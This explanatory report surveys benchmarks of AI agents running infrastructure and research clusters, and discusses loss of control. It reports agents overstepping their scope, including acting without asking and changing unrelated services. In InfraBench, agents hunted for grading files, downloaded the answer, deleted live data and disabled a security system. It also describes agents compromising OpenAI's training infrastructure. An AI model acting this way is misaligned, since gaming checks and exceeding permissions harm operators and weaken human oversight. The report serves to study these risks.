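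DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps, because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked the user. A test that only counted finished tasks would rank it first. The harness also affects how often an agent asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked the user in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and in 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes it easier for a model to ask. Asking lets the user, who knows which database they meant, make the decision, so a company may be able to get more useful human involvement by choosing a different harness.

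The models were small or dated, and stronger ones may guess less. Ji and colleagues simulated the heavier tools, including the one for controlling Kubernetes. They accept only one correct action per task, so an agent that took another sensible action may be counted as overstepping. A real engineer would also know more about the company than these agents did, such as which of two databases it still uses.

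How often the agents acted too broadly also depended on the type of system. On most kinds of task, such as managing code branches or release files, they did so in 14% to 38% of runs. The figure was 59.8% for deployments and traffic, and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, though the last figure comes from only a few tasks. In these systems, one change to a routing rule or an alert setting can affect services that the user never mentioned. Ji and colleagues recommend letting agents work without approval where a mistake would affect only one object, and keeping a person involved for deployments, traffic and capacity, which are what an agent usually has to change to end an outage.

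## Keeping a service running while faults keep arriving: SRE-Marathon

SREGym and Incident-Arena start each run with a fresh system, introduce a fault, and stop when the agent has finished. On-call engineers rarely work this way. If a repair leaves a bad setting behind, the setting is still there when the next alert arrives, and the engineer has to work out whether the new alert comes from the old problem.

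In the *SRE-Marathon* benchmark (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an agent looks after a running application for about an hour and a half while roughly sixty faults arrive, several at a time. The best agent scored 41.3 out of 100, and in the main runs no system tested repaired more than 2.4% of the faults.

### Why separate incidents are not enough

Engineers running a real service have to notice incidents themselves in a stream of alerts, many of them noise, and decide which alerts share a cause. Incidents overlap, so working on one delays work on the others, and a repair to one service can disrupt a healthy one. Many failures begin with a change the company made. Tian and colleagues cite a study of a large cloud service in which bugs in code and configuration accounted for 39.5% of high-severity incidents.

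Skill at single tasks doesn't fully carry over to a stream of them. In *AOS-Bench*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five combinations of model and harness ordinary computer tasks, such as compiling a program, first one at a time and then arriving over time on a shared machine. When 20 tasks arrived within an hour, every combination scored 13 to 23 points lower than on the same tasks alone. With ten tasks, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored almost the same on single tasks (74.9% and 74.3%), but 53.9% and 68.1% on the stream. Most of the loss with 20 tasks came from tasks that agents never picked up, had not finished by the deadline, or completed after using too much memory. Agents did about as well on the tasks they finished normally as they had when working on one task at a time.

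Engineers also spend much of their shifts waiting. Time horizons from the evaluation group METR estimate the length of tasks a model can complete, not how well it watches for trouble. *SentinelBench* (2026) tests this by having agents monitor a changing web interface and act when a condition is met, and it records how quickly they react.

### How a run works

Each SRE-Marathon run installs one of three practice applications that earlier benchmarks also used: Online Boutique, Train Ticket or the Astronomy Shop, which here has 20 services. Simulated users send requests throughout. For an hour, a program called the fault orchestrator introduces a new fault about once a minute on average, and the rate quadruples from start to end. The orchestrator removes each fault after four to twelve minutes. About six faults are active at once on average, and 10 or 11 at the peak. The run then continues for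 half an hour with no new faults.

The orchestrator draws faults from a catalogue of 700, in proportions based on the cloud-service study. A random seed fixes the sequence, so every agent can face the same one. Some faults are changes to code or configuration that look sensible. In one example, a new price check reads only the whole-number part of a price, so the shop rejects valid prices below one dollar. Each of these code patches passes the service's own automated tests before the orchestrator releases it. An agent can roll the service back to its previous version, correct a setting, or write its own patch and send it through the same release process.

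Other faults come from outside the application, for example when the orchestrator makes a service slow or unreachable. Agents can't see the tool that causes these faults. They also apparently have no direct way to undo a fault that cuts off a service with a network policy, because none of their tools can edit one. The highest achievable repair rate may therefore be below 100%.

The benchmark wakes the agent every two minutes and gives it up to 110 seconds to work. Each time, the agent starts as a new process with the full history of alerts and a private workspace, where it can keep notes for the next wake-up. During the hour of faults, about two new faults arrive per wake-up. The benchmark uses 44 alert rules, one of which fires when more than 10% of requests at the application's entry point have failed for a minute. Nothing groups the alerts into incidents, and 39% to 76% of alerts, depending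 on the application, could belong to more than one active fault.

The agent has 19 tools. Ten only read data such as logs, traces or source code, and one files incident reports. The other eight support changes: restarting pods, rolling back, changing the number of pods, editing a setting, switching a feature on or off, and three steps for patching source code. No person approves the agent's actions, but a policy layer, a program between the agent and the cluster, checks each change. It confines changes to the test's own resources and limits how many the agent can make per wake-up. For every change except a restart, the agent must also name an incident it has already reported. The rules forbid reading protected secrets, deleting the application's namespace (its section of the cluster) and editing the benchmark's rules.

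### The Marathon-Score

For each fault, three numbers record how far the agent got, and each is either 0 or 1:

- a = 1 if the agent reported an incident that matches the fault and includes at least one of its alerts (correlation).
- b = 1 if it named exactly the right service and the right artifact, such as the faulty setting (localization).
- c = 1 if its own change fixed the fault before the orchestrator removed it (repair).

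A fourth number, d, is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation at any point in the run. With F as the number of faults, the score is

Marathon-Score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × (1/F) × Σ (a + ab + abc)/3

Because of the products, locating a fault counts only if the agent also correlated it, and repairing a fault counts only if the agent also located it. Suppose a run has 60 faults, and the agent correlates 30, locates 12 of those and repairs one of the 12. The score is 100 × (30 + 12 + 1) ÷ (3 × 60) = 100 × 43/180, or 23.9. One attempt to read a secret would halve it to 11.9, even if the policy layer blocked the attempt. A second attempt would not lower the score further.

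An agent that sorted every alert correctly but made no changes to the system would score 33.3. An agent that fixed a fault with a restart, without naming the cause, would earn credit only for correlation. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of how well users were served, and the scores for each stage are worth reading separately.

A program does all the scoring from recorded data, so verdicts don't vary as they do with a model judge like SREGym's. However, a correct diagnosis scores zero if it names the cause in words that aren't on the benchmark's list of accepted names.

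For the effect on users, Tian and colleagues estimate how many requests failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds:

D = ∫ min(1, e(t) + ℓ(t)) · q(t) dt

Here e(t) is the share of requests that fail at time t, ℓ(t) the share that are too slow, and q(t) the number of requests per second. The degradation level is D divided by its value in a run with the same faults in which nobody acted. Suppose a shop serves 10 requests per second during an agent's run, and the share of bad ones climbs steadily from 0 to 20% over one minute and falls back over the next. That makes 120 bad requests. If there were 240 in the run without action, the degradation level is 50%. If the agent's run had produced 300, the level would be 125%, and users would have been better off without the agent.

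### Results of the main runs

Tian and colleagues ran nine agents, each with two models, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They also ran Runbook, a program that uses no model. It looks up each type of alert in a fixed list and carries out the matching action, such as a rollback for a high error rate or a restart for a failing pod. The table shows selected results, averaged over the three applications.

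| Method | Model | Correlated | Located | Repaired | Degradation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 92.1% | 41.3 |
| Runbook | none | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 111.0% | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 84.5% | 31.3 |
| ORBIT | GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 98.6% | 25.9 |
| ReAct | Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 86.9% | 25.4 |
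| RAG | Kimi K2.5 | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0% | 150.5% | 23.5 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 85.6% | 20.4 |
| OpsMem | Kimi K2.5 | 58.7% | 0.6% | 0% | 124.3% | 19.8 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 80.7% | 14.3 |

The 19 combinations of method and model faced about 3,400 faults in total. Only three went through all three stages, and Keep-agent handled all of them. Runbook beat every agent except Keep-agent with Kimi.

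Keep-agent relies heavily on fixed rules. It groups alerts with Keep, an open-source alert manager, and then calls the model once per wake-up for a diagnosis and a repair plan. RAG uses the same prompt and telemetry-gathering method but lets the model group the alerts. With Kimi, RAG correlated 42.6% of faults and Keep-agent 77.5%; with Luna, the figures were 19.9% and 65.6%. So these models did much better when ordinary software organised their work. AOS-Bench provides similar evidence. When Zhu and colleagues used a program to run GLM-5.3 on two tasks at a time, the model scored within four points of the best policy in which it managed its own workload.

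In 7 of the 19 combinations, users were worse off than if nobody had acted. RAG with Kimi was the worst, with about 50% more bad requests. The smaller differences are less reliable because the comparison uses only a single recording of each application without intervention. ORBIT, an agent that Tian and colleagues built to keep track of incidents between wake-ups, made no changes to the system, yet its degradation levels were 92.8% and 98.6%, so a few points either way can be chance. OpsMem with Kimi reached 124% after only five actions in three runs, so either one of those actions did a lot of damage or chance can account for much more than a few points.

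No agent attempted a forbidden operation. This is weak evidence of good behaviour, because few repairs would give an agent a reason to delete a whole namespace or read a secret. Actions outside the part of the system affected by the incident were more common, making up 22% of ReAct's actions with Kimi and 35% with Luna.

Results also depended on which faults came up. ReAct with Kimi scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0 on the Astronomy Shop with three different seeds, although the last run also used a different cluster. The main comparison used the same seed for every method, which makes it fairer, but another seed could easily change the order of methods that scored within a few points of each other.

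### The right service and the wrong remedy

As the faults piled up, most agents wrote more reports but did little more to fix the faults. The number of calls they made to file alerts, name a cause or update an incident's status rose from 3.9 to 35.5 per wake-up for ReAct, and from 13.3 to 152.2 for ORBIT. To keep up with ORBIT at its busiest, a supervisor would have had to read more than one update per second.

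When agents acted, they usually chose the right service. 44 of the 46 actions ReAct took with Kimi were on services with an active fault that was never repaired. Keep-agent correctly located 34% of the faults but did not act on them, and Claude Code missed 56% altogether.

Tian and colleagues compare two runs with the same type of fault, a specification that names the wrong version of a program's image. Rolling back fixes it. In the run on Online Boutique, the fault hit the checkout service at minute 62, while four other faults were active. Keep-agent grouped the alerts, found the cause and rolled the service back at minute 65. The service was healthy by minute 70, two minutes before the orchestrator would have removed the fault.

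On the Astronomy Shop, Claude Code also found the affected service, but it tried two configuration changes that did not help and a patch that the policy layer rejected. It rolled the service back at minute 52. The orchestrator removed the fault at minute 54, before the rollback had taken effect, so the repair did not count.

At a company, the fault would still have been there and the late rollback would probably have worked. SRE-Marathon's repair rate therefore doesn't distinguish agents that would never have fixed the fault from agents that were a few minutes late. If a person took five minutes to check each change, many good repairs would also come too late to count, although the check might be well worth the delay on a real service.

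### Fewer faults and more time

Tian and colleagues also ran ReAct with Kimi on shorter schedules of five or ten faults. Each fault in these runs lasted until the end unless the agent repaired it.

| Faults per run | Runs | Correlated | Located | Repaired | All three stages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 38.9 |
| 10 | 6 | 72.8% | 28.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% | 34.8 |
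| About 60 | 3 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 0% | 25.4 |

The share of correlated faults changed little, but repairs fell from half the faults to almost none. Kimi can repair systems when it has fewer problems and more time. It also did so on SREGym, where Clark and colleagues found that STRATUS with Kimi repaired about 40% of single incidents. The comparison can't separate the effect of crowding from the effect of faults that disappear. The short runs also differed in their clusters, seeds and intervals between wake-ups.

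In the five-fault runs, ReAct repaired 15 of 30 faults but located only 6, so it made at least nine repairs without a correct diagnosis. The same pattern appeared in SREGym.

### What stronger models might do

Tian and colleagues chose Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which are not the strongest models available, because a team with many alerts a day would need something affordable. They kept each run below $8, and the coding agents had to stop at 150,000 tokens per wake-up. By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published an SRE-Marathon run with a frontier model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

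A stronger model might choose better remedies, since the agents often acted on the right service and failed anyway. On SREGym-Lite, the best agents now repair every fault. But a stronger model would still be limited by speed. Most agents took around three minutes to detect a fault in SRE-Marathon, agents on Incident-Arena took a median of 3.3 minutes to make their first correct change after being told about a problem, and the checkout service took up to five more minutes to recover after its rollback. The total is about 11 minutes, and even the longest faults last only 12. Keep-agent's successful run was faster, so a quick agent could do better, but repair rates would probably remain well below those on single incidents.

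AOS-Bench did include stronger models. With 20 tasks, Claude Opus 5 kept 83% of its single-task score and GPT-5.6 Sol kept 75%. Both drops were much smaller than the drop in repairs on SRE-Marathon. However, the tasks in AOS-Bench were independent, so failing one didn't break the others.

Tian and colleagues did not test human engineers either. Google's engineers needed about five and a half hours for the image outage, and a team facing sixty faults in an hour would probably leave most unrepaired too. So the low scores don't show that agents are worse than people at this work. They also don't show how a frontier agent would do at a normal rate of faults.

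### Agents on call at companies

Some companies already use agents on real services for months at a time. Anthropic's *Claude on call* says that Claude has been the first responder when the company's systems for building and testing code fail. Its first analysis arrives a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an agent at Amazon's coding service Kiro that diagnosed a stalled model in 13 minutes and 35 seconds. Both times are longer than any fault in SRE-Marathon lasts, but both teams consider their agents a success.

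These agents mostly investigate. At Kiro, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, and an engineer decides what to do. At Anthropic, the most common kind of fix is a code change that the engineer on call reviews, merges and deploys. Neither account shows that an agent alone can keep a service running.

Long use does let an agent learn from earlier incidents, which a test of separate incidents can't show. Claude keeps a file of lessons from past incidents and reads it before each new investigation. Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Long Game*, tested such notes on SREGym and found that their agent repaired faults 38% faster on average when it had its own notes from an earlier run. Those notes came from the same benchmark, so the gain on unfamiliar faults would probably be smaller. Notes can also go out of date. If an old note says that a program crashes without a certain setting,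 an agent might restore that setting when the program no longer needs it. Engineers can read and correct the notes in this system, so they can supervise the agent between incidents, when they have more time.

There is less evidence about agents that change live systems by themselves. Rachleff and colleagues report that Devin handled half of the incidents at AngelList, a customer, from start to finish. This is a vendor's figure, and they don't say how the same incidents would have gone without Devin. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systems that use language models for operations. Fourteen only advised people, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes within strict limits. Neither of those two had been tested in a controlled comparison on a live service that measured both recovery and harm. SRE-Marathon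 makes this kind of comparison on a practice system, where it compares agents with taking no action. A company could run a similar trial by letting an agent handle a random half of its minor incidents and comparing failed requests, time to recovery and any new damage with the other half.

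## Building infrastructure and running research clusters

Besides responding to incidents, the people who run infrastructure have to install new systems, replace failed machines, prepare software releases and, at an AI company, keep training runs going. If agents could repair outages but do none of this other work, a company would still need engineers who know its systems well.

### Deployment, recovery and cleanup

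InfraBench covers more of the work of building infrastructure and running research clusters than most tests of incident response do. Gao and colleagues based its 12 tasks partly on interviews with people who run university computing centres. Depending on the task, the agent works on containers, virtual machines or physical servers. It usually has 30 minutes and full administrator rights.

In the deployment task, the agent installs Ceph, which stores data across many machines. In most of the other tasks, it has to recover something, such as a server without power or a database machine that has stopped responding. Three concern configuration drift, in which a running system's settings no longer match the intended ones.

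No task requires a migration yet, but Gao and colleagues plan to add tasks in which the agent must redesign a running system and move it to the new design while it stays available. In their example, a cluster has run out of network addresses for new pods. Freeing a few addresses would end the incident, but the agent would also have to fix the shortage permanently. The verifier would then replay the surge in demand that caused the incident.

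InfraBench can check a system right after the agent finishes, under sustained load, after a restart, and at the end of its life, when nothing temporary should remain. Each task uses only some of these checks, and harder checks count for more. If a share p of all attempts passed a check, its weight is

w = (1 − p) + 0.1

In a hypothetical task, 90% of attempts pass each of seven easy checks and only 10% pass an eighth, harder one. The easy checks weigh 0.2 each and the hard one weighs 1. An agent that fails only the hard check scores 1.4 ÷ 2.4, or 0.58, although it passed seven of the eight checks.

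Gao and colleagues gave 18 combinations of model and harness three attempts at each task. Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code had the highest mean score, 89.2%, and completed 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly (78%). All 18 combinations restored the server's power in every attempt, working remotely through a control channel that works even when the server is off. Scores on the Ceph installation varied far more, from 0.03 to a perfect 1.00, which only Claude Opus 4.8 reached. One deployment task is too few to show that building systems is harder for agents than repairing them.

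Agents did worst on cleanup, but all the cleanup checks come from two tasks. One recreates a real incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server's new identity did not match the central registry, so users could not download data. The best attempts usually restored the downloads but left a marker that still showed the incident as open, which only 1 of 54 attempts cleared.

In the other cleanup task, the agent has to correct drifted settings in Slurm, a job scheduler that decides when and on which machines each user's computing job runs. No combination averaged more than 0.49, and eight scored exactly 0.49, which suggests that they all missed the same checks. Gao and colleagues note that operators seldom spell out such obligations in a benchmark's instructions. The agents may therefore have failed less from lack of skill than from not knowing local expectations, which a new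 employee could learn by asking a colleague.

An AI judge also reviewed 16,511 commands from the runs and flagged 27. In 22 of these, the agent was looking for the grading files or the answer, and one combination twice downloaded the published solution. In the other five, some agents deleted live copies of data they were supposed to reconcile, and two switched off a security system across the Ceph machines because one of its rules was in the way. Logs are missing for many runs of some combinations, so there may have been more cases.

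### Building, monitoring and testing software

Before a program can run in a cluster, someone has to turn its source code into a working release. DevOps is the practice of treating this work and the later operation of the program as one process. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DevOps-Gym*, split it into four stages and collected about 700 tasks from more than 30 real projects in the programming languages Java and Go:

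- Build: repair a project that no longer compiles, or set up a new way of building it.
- Monitor: watch a running program with ordinary command-line tools and name the problem, such as a memory leak.
- Repair: fix a bug in the code from a written description.
- Test: write a test that fails on the faulty code and passes on the corrected code.

They ran eight combinations of harness and model. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 was the best or joint best at every stage.

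| Stage | Tasks | Best pass rate | Average of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 54 | 51.9% | 25.2% |
| Monitor | about 30 | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| Repair | 310 | 23.9% | 13.9% |
| Test | 310 | 13.9% | 6.2% |

Test writing has the lowest pass rates, but monitoring is arguably the weakest stage. The monitoring instructions list five kinds of problem, and some programs are healthy, so random guessing among these six answers would be right about 17% of the time. The best agent barely beat that, and the other seven did worse.

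In 37% of the failed monitoring runs that Tang and colleagues read, the agent took a single reading when it needed to keep watching. In 26% it gave an answer without finishing the investigation, and in another 26% it collected the right measurements but misread or ignored them. In the rest it sampled too rarely, for example every 60 seconds, and missed short spikes. The agents failed as much by stopping too early or checking too rarely as by lacking knowledge, and a harness that took the readings itself might prevent many of these failures.

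Fourteen further tasks require agents to go through all four stages in sequence on one project, and no agent completed any of these tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired the code in three, each time after misdiagnosing the problem. Agents tested on SREGym also made working repairs after wrong diagnoses, so the pattern extends beyond Kubernetes faults.

All the models date from 2025, so these pass rates would probably be much higher today. DevOps-Gym also doesn't test managing infrastructure itself, because cloud services and Kubernetes clusters change too much for repeatable tests. *FDE-Bench* (2026) fills part of this gap with 136 tasks in which the agent writes container or Kubernetes configurations. Its verifier rebuilds the deployment from the agent's files and checks the result against a specification.

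### Administration from the command line

Terminal-Bench, a widely used test of command-line work, covers system administration, among other subjects. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Each consists of a written instruction, a container to work in, tests that decide whether the agent succeeded, and a sample solution. The tasks include configuring systems, compiling code and debugging a broken environment.

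InfraBench borrowed one of these tasks, in which the agent has to recover data from a damaged database whose latest changes exist only in a separate file, the write-ahead log. If the agent opens the database to inspect it, the database program may clean up the log and discard the pages needed for the recovery. Agents from 13 of InfraBench's 18 combinations made this kind of mistake at least once. So an agent with permission only to inspect a system may still be able to destroy data. Giving the agent a copy of the files would avoid this danger.

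Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores combine all kinds of task, so they are a weak measure of system administration in particular. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 21 of a sample of 36 tasks (58%) using the benchmark's own basic harness, and stronger models have since appeared. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that hand-written terminal tasks often differ from developers' everyday work, so a high score may not mean an agent is competent at that work. It builds its own tasks from recordings of people using a terminal.

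### How a training run differs from a web service

Research clusters, where companies train AI models and run experiments, are the machines that matter most for loss of control. Much of the work of running them resembles ordinary operations, but the jobs, mistakes and stakes are different.

A web service handles many short requests that don't depend on each other, so losing one pod does little harm. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, work on the same model and keep exchanging results, so a single faulty GPU can stop all of them. Engineers limit the lost work by regularly saving a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state from which the run can continue.

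Suppose a run on 10,000 GPUs saves a checkpoint every three hours, and each GPU costs $2 per hour (invented numbers). A crash loses an hour and a half of work on average, or 15,000 GPU-hours, which cost $30,000. While the GPUs sit idle, they cost another $20,000 per hour. If the engineer on call needs 30 minutes to wake up, read an agent's diagnosis and approve a restart, the delay costs $10,000, so the company has a strong reason to let the agent restart the run by itself.

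That may be sensible for a plain restart, because the agent repeats a known step and a failed restart loses little more than time. The danger is greater when the agent also changes something, such as the data or the settings that control how fast the model learns. A serious fault in a web service usually produces errors within minutes, but a mistake in training code may only make the finished model slightly worse. The company might not discover this until weeks later, and going back to an old checkpoint would then throw away everything the model had learned since.

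Long jobs make some supervision easier. A run that lasts weeks leaves time to review a proposed change to the data before it takes effect, time that an engineer in the middle of an outage doesn't have. People could require approval for data changes but let agents restart jobs on their own, without losing much control over the result.

Developers also use research clusters to train the agents' successors. An agent that repairs an online shop can harm the shop and its customers, but an agent with permission to change training code, training data or the software that monitors other agents could affect how the next model behaves, or how much of its behaviour people can see. It could do this by accident, through an ordinary bug.

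### Making training and serving faster

Running a model for users (serving, or inference) needs the same expensive chips as training, so software that gets more out of each chip directly speeds up research. *RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can write such software. It has 20 tasks, 16 on serving and four on training, that use between one and 32 chips. The models in these tasks range from 1.7 billion parameters to Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

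In each task, the agent starts with a working system, set up according to the system developers' official instructions, and has eight hours to make it faster. The agent may rewrite any part of the software, down to the routines that run on the chips. For the serving tasks, it also gets a written procedure for finding what slows a system down. The verifier then installs the agent's changes on clean machines and measures the speed from a separate job, so the agent can't tamper with the measurement.

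Each task has a quality test, because a faster system doesn't help if the model gives worse answers. On serving tasks, the model usually has to pass a standard exam. On training tasks, the verifier replays fixed inputs and compares the model's errors and updates, step by step, with those of the original system. This catches some of the mistakes that could go unnoticed in a real run. An AI judge also checks the record of the agent's work for cheating.

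The table shows how many tasks each model sped up by more than 10% without failing these checks. The median speedup is relative to the original system, so 1.33 means a third more output from the same chips.

| Model | Sped up by over 10% | Median speedup | Average time used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16 of 20 | 1.33 | 3 h 36 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 of 10 | 1.34 | 3 h 25 min |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 of 20 | 1.28 | 5 h 26 min |
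| Qwen3.8-Max | 14 of 20 | 1.21 | 6 h 53 min |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 20 | 1.28 | 6 h 29 min |
| Kimi K3 | 12 of 20 | 1.13 | 5 h 9 min |
| Seed Evolving | 10 of 20 | 1.09 | 5 h 42 min |

Opus 5.5 has only ten results because errors from its provider's safety policy stopped its other ten attempts. Wu and colleagues left those ten out of its average, so its row isn't comparable with the others. Each model attempted each task once, so small differences between rows could be luck.

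Some gains were much larger than the medians. GPT-6 Astra made GLM-5.3, a model with 744 billion parameters, run 1.8 times as fast by writing a new routine for the part that relates words to each other. Opus 5.5 made LLaDA, a small text model, run 6.1 times as fast.

These systems had plenty of room for improvement. Wu and colleagues estimated the best speed that each task's chips could reach in theory, and the original LLaDA system ran at 14% of it. After Opus's changes it ran at about 88%. They also score each result by how much of the gap the agent closed. With t_b as the original system's time for a fixed amount of work, t as the agent's and t_sol as the theoretical best, the score is

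S = (t_b − t_sol) ÷ ((t − t_sol) + (t_b − t_sol))

An agent that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that reaches the theoretical best scores 1. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.667 over the 20 tasks, which corresponds to closing half the gap between the starting point and the theoretical best.

Of the 130 results from all seven models, 86 passed the 10% mark, 35 were valid but fell short of it, and nine scored zero. Of those nine systems, four would not start on the clean machines, and four failed the quality test or had no passing result. In the ninth, the agent had changed a setting that the rules did not allow it to change, although its system still produced intelligible speech.

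A research team could therefore already get useful speedups from agents if it had a good test of whether the system still worked. The people who write those tests would still do an important part of the work. But RSIBench-Infra's tasks all start from a healthy system and introduce no faults, so a score on them is weak evidence of whether an agent could rescue a failed run.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

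*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents working without help completed 46% of OpenAI researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the 25% result as a 75% failure rate on complex inference coding tasks.

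An earlier post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company measured such rates in September. An AI agent reads the record of a researcher's session with another agent, estimates how long a person would have needed, and judges whether the other agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions with unclear outcomes and data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November figures were presumably measured in a similar way.

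These numbers are closer to real work than a benchmark score, because researchers wanted the results, but they are harder to interpret. Researchers choose what to delegate and may have picked different tasks in October than in March, so the doubling is not a clean measure of improvement. The judge can also be wrong, for instance if a flaw in the agent's code shows up only after the session. Someone may also have checked the result of an unaided success.

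Whether 79% is good enough depends on how many times an agent has to succeed. If it had a 79% chance of getting each check of a training run right, independently of the others, it would get seven in a row right only 19% of the time (0.79⁷). A company could let such an agent monitor the run, but would want a second alarm. The figure is still far above DevOps-Gym's monitoring results. The agents here are a year newer, and a training run records its own measurements, so the agent doesn't have to collect them.

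The 25% for serving code seems to conflict with RSIBench-Infra, where GPT-6 Astra sped up 80% of the systems, most of them serving systems. Differences between the tasks could explain this. RSIBench-Infra gives the agent a working system, a number to improve and up to eight hours. It starts from public recipes that can be made much faster, while OpenAI has probably already made the easy improvements to its own code. A researcher's request may also be less clear about what counts as finished.

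Agents needed more help on longer tasks. In the six months before the September post, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's success rate for such tasks therefore partly reflects human help.

The September post also describes a change in who keeps the research infrastructure working. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Fewer people also asked for help in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. Staff report that agents are very good at this troubleshooting. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for the equivalent of 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

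### Problems that held up real projects

InfraBench, DevOps-Gym and RSIBench-Infra do not include a task in which the agent has to rescue a failed training run. The closest test is OpenAI-Proof Q&A, an internal benchmark that OpenAI described in its 2025 GPT-5 system card (a report on the model's abilities and risks). It has 20 research and engineering problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, and some of them affected the outcome of large training runs.

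The agent gets the code and records from the work and has to explain what went wrong. The cause might be a subtle bug, an unexpected slowdown or a strange training metric. Graders mark each explanation as right or wrong. OpenAI's 2025 models solved very few of the problems, but those results are a poor guide to what GPT-6 Astra can do.

The test has an advantage over injected faults because nobody designed its problems to be solvable, and a team of experts had trouble with each one. This selection also makes the test hard, since it leaves out the many routine failures that engineers fix in an hour. An agent could score close to zero and still do most of the daily work on a cluster. Because the problems are private, they are unlikely to appear in other companies' training data, but outsiders can't check the grading or compare models from different developers. The test also requires an agent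 only to explain each problem, not to fix it.

### Agents on the machines that train their successors

On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service that it used for training. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Some experiments in the following weeks were meant to test the new safeguards.

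People could still stop the machines and rebuild the service under new rules, even at a company whose agents ran for more hours than its researchers worked. But they acted after the agents had already got in. Stopping also took time away from research, and a similar shutdown becomes more disruptive as a company relies more on agents for its daily work.

OpenAI imposed a narrower restriction on 7 August, when it confined GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the share of GPUs used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The share used for other models rose by 17.2%. Because those models used far more GPUs to begin with, this rise made up for about 85% of the drop, and the total hardly changed. Someone with the authority to restrict one model can slow work on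 it, but the GPUs are soon put to other uses.

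## What makes a human chokepoint nominal

OpenAI could shut down its container service in July 2026 because its engineers still had the authority to stop it and the knowledge to rebuild it. A company can lose either through its own decisions about what to hand over to agents, even if no agent misbehaves. What agents could take over depends on their skill, but whether people remain a real check also depends on where a company puts its agents, what it lets them do, how it asks people to approve their actions, and whether its engineers stay in practice.

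### Where an agent works and what it may touch

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three features of a deployment that affect the risk of loss of control: criticality, access and permissions. Criticality is the importance of the systems the AI works with. Access is the resources and channels through which it can affect the world, such as an internet connection or a cloud account, and permissions are the actions it is allowed to take with them.

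Two agents with the same benchmark score can differ on all three. An AI with access to cloud infrastructure may be able to create new machines for itself or copy out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), while a customer service chatbot can do neither. Bengio and colleagues add that companies may face pressure to reduce such limits when the limits are costly or slow to develop.

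In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research turn a similar scheme into practical steps. They use "affordances" where the *International AI Safety Report* uses "access", and they replace criticality with "deployment context", which combines the environment with the job. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is a much smaller risk than one that helps the army choose targets. By the same reasoning, an agent that summarises logs on a research cluster is a smaller risk than one that edits training jobs there. Stix and colleagues count AI research as a high-stakes context, along with critical infrastructure and the military.

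One recommendation is to ask, for each affordance, whether the task needs it and what else it would make possible. Suppose a repair agent has to add machines when traffic rises. It needs some access to the cloud provider's controls, but if that access includes managing accounts and credentials, the agent could also give itself more resources or wider privileges. A company can keep the affordance but narrow the permission, for example by letting the agent add up to ten machines and blocking its access to accounts.

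Permission to run any code on a machine undoes most other limits on an AI's permissions. According to Stix and colleagues, an AI with this permission can act without its overseer's knowledge, so the person is practically out of the loop. Most of the live benchmarks give agents something close to it, since an agent that can run arbitrary commands is easier to test and usually more capable. A company that wants an agent to perform as well as it did on the benchmark may therefore have to grant it the same permissions.

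Stix and colleagues expect these limits to weaken because tighter limits make an AI less useful and a more capable AI may persuade people to loosen them. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has enough ability and access that misalignment, or a plain malfunction, could cause a loss of control. They argue that most paths from that state eventually lead to a loss of control. Their argument relies on a small risk becoming likely to happen if it lasts long enough, so its strength depends on the size of the risk, which they do not estimate. Over 50 years, a 1% chance per year adds up to about 39%, while a chance of one in 10,000 per year adds up to 0.5%.

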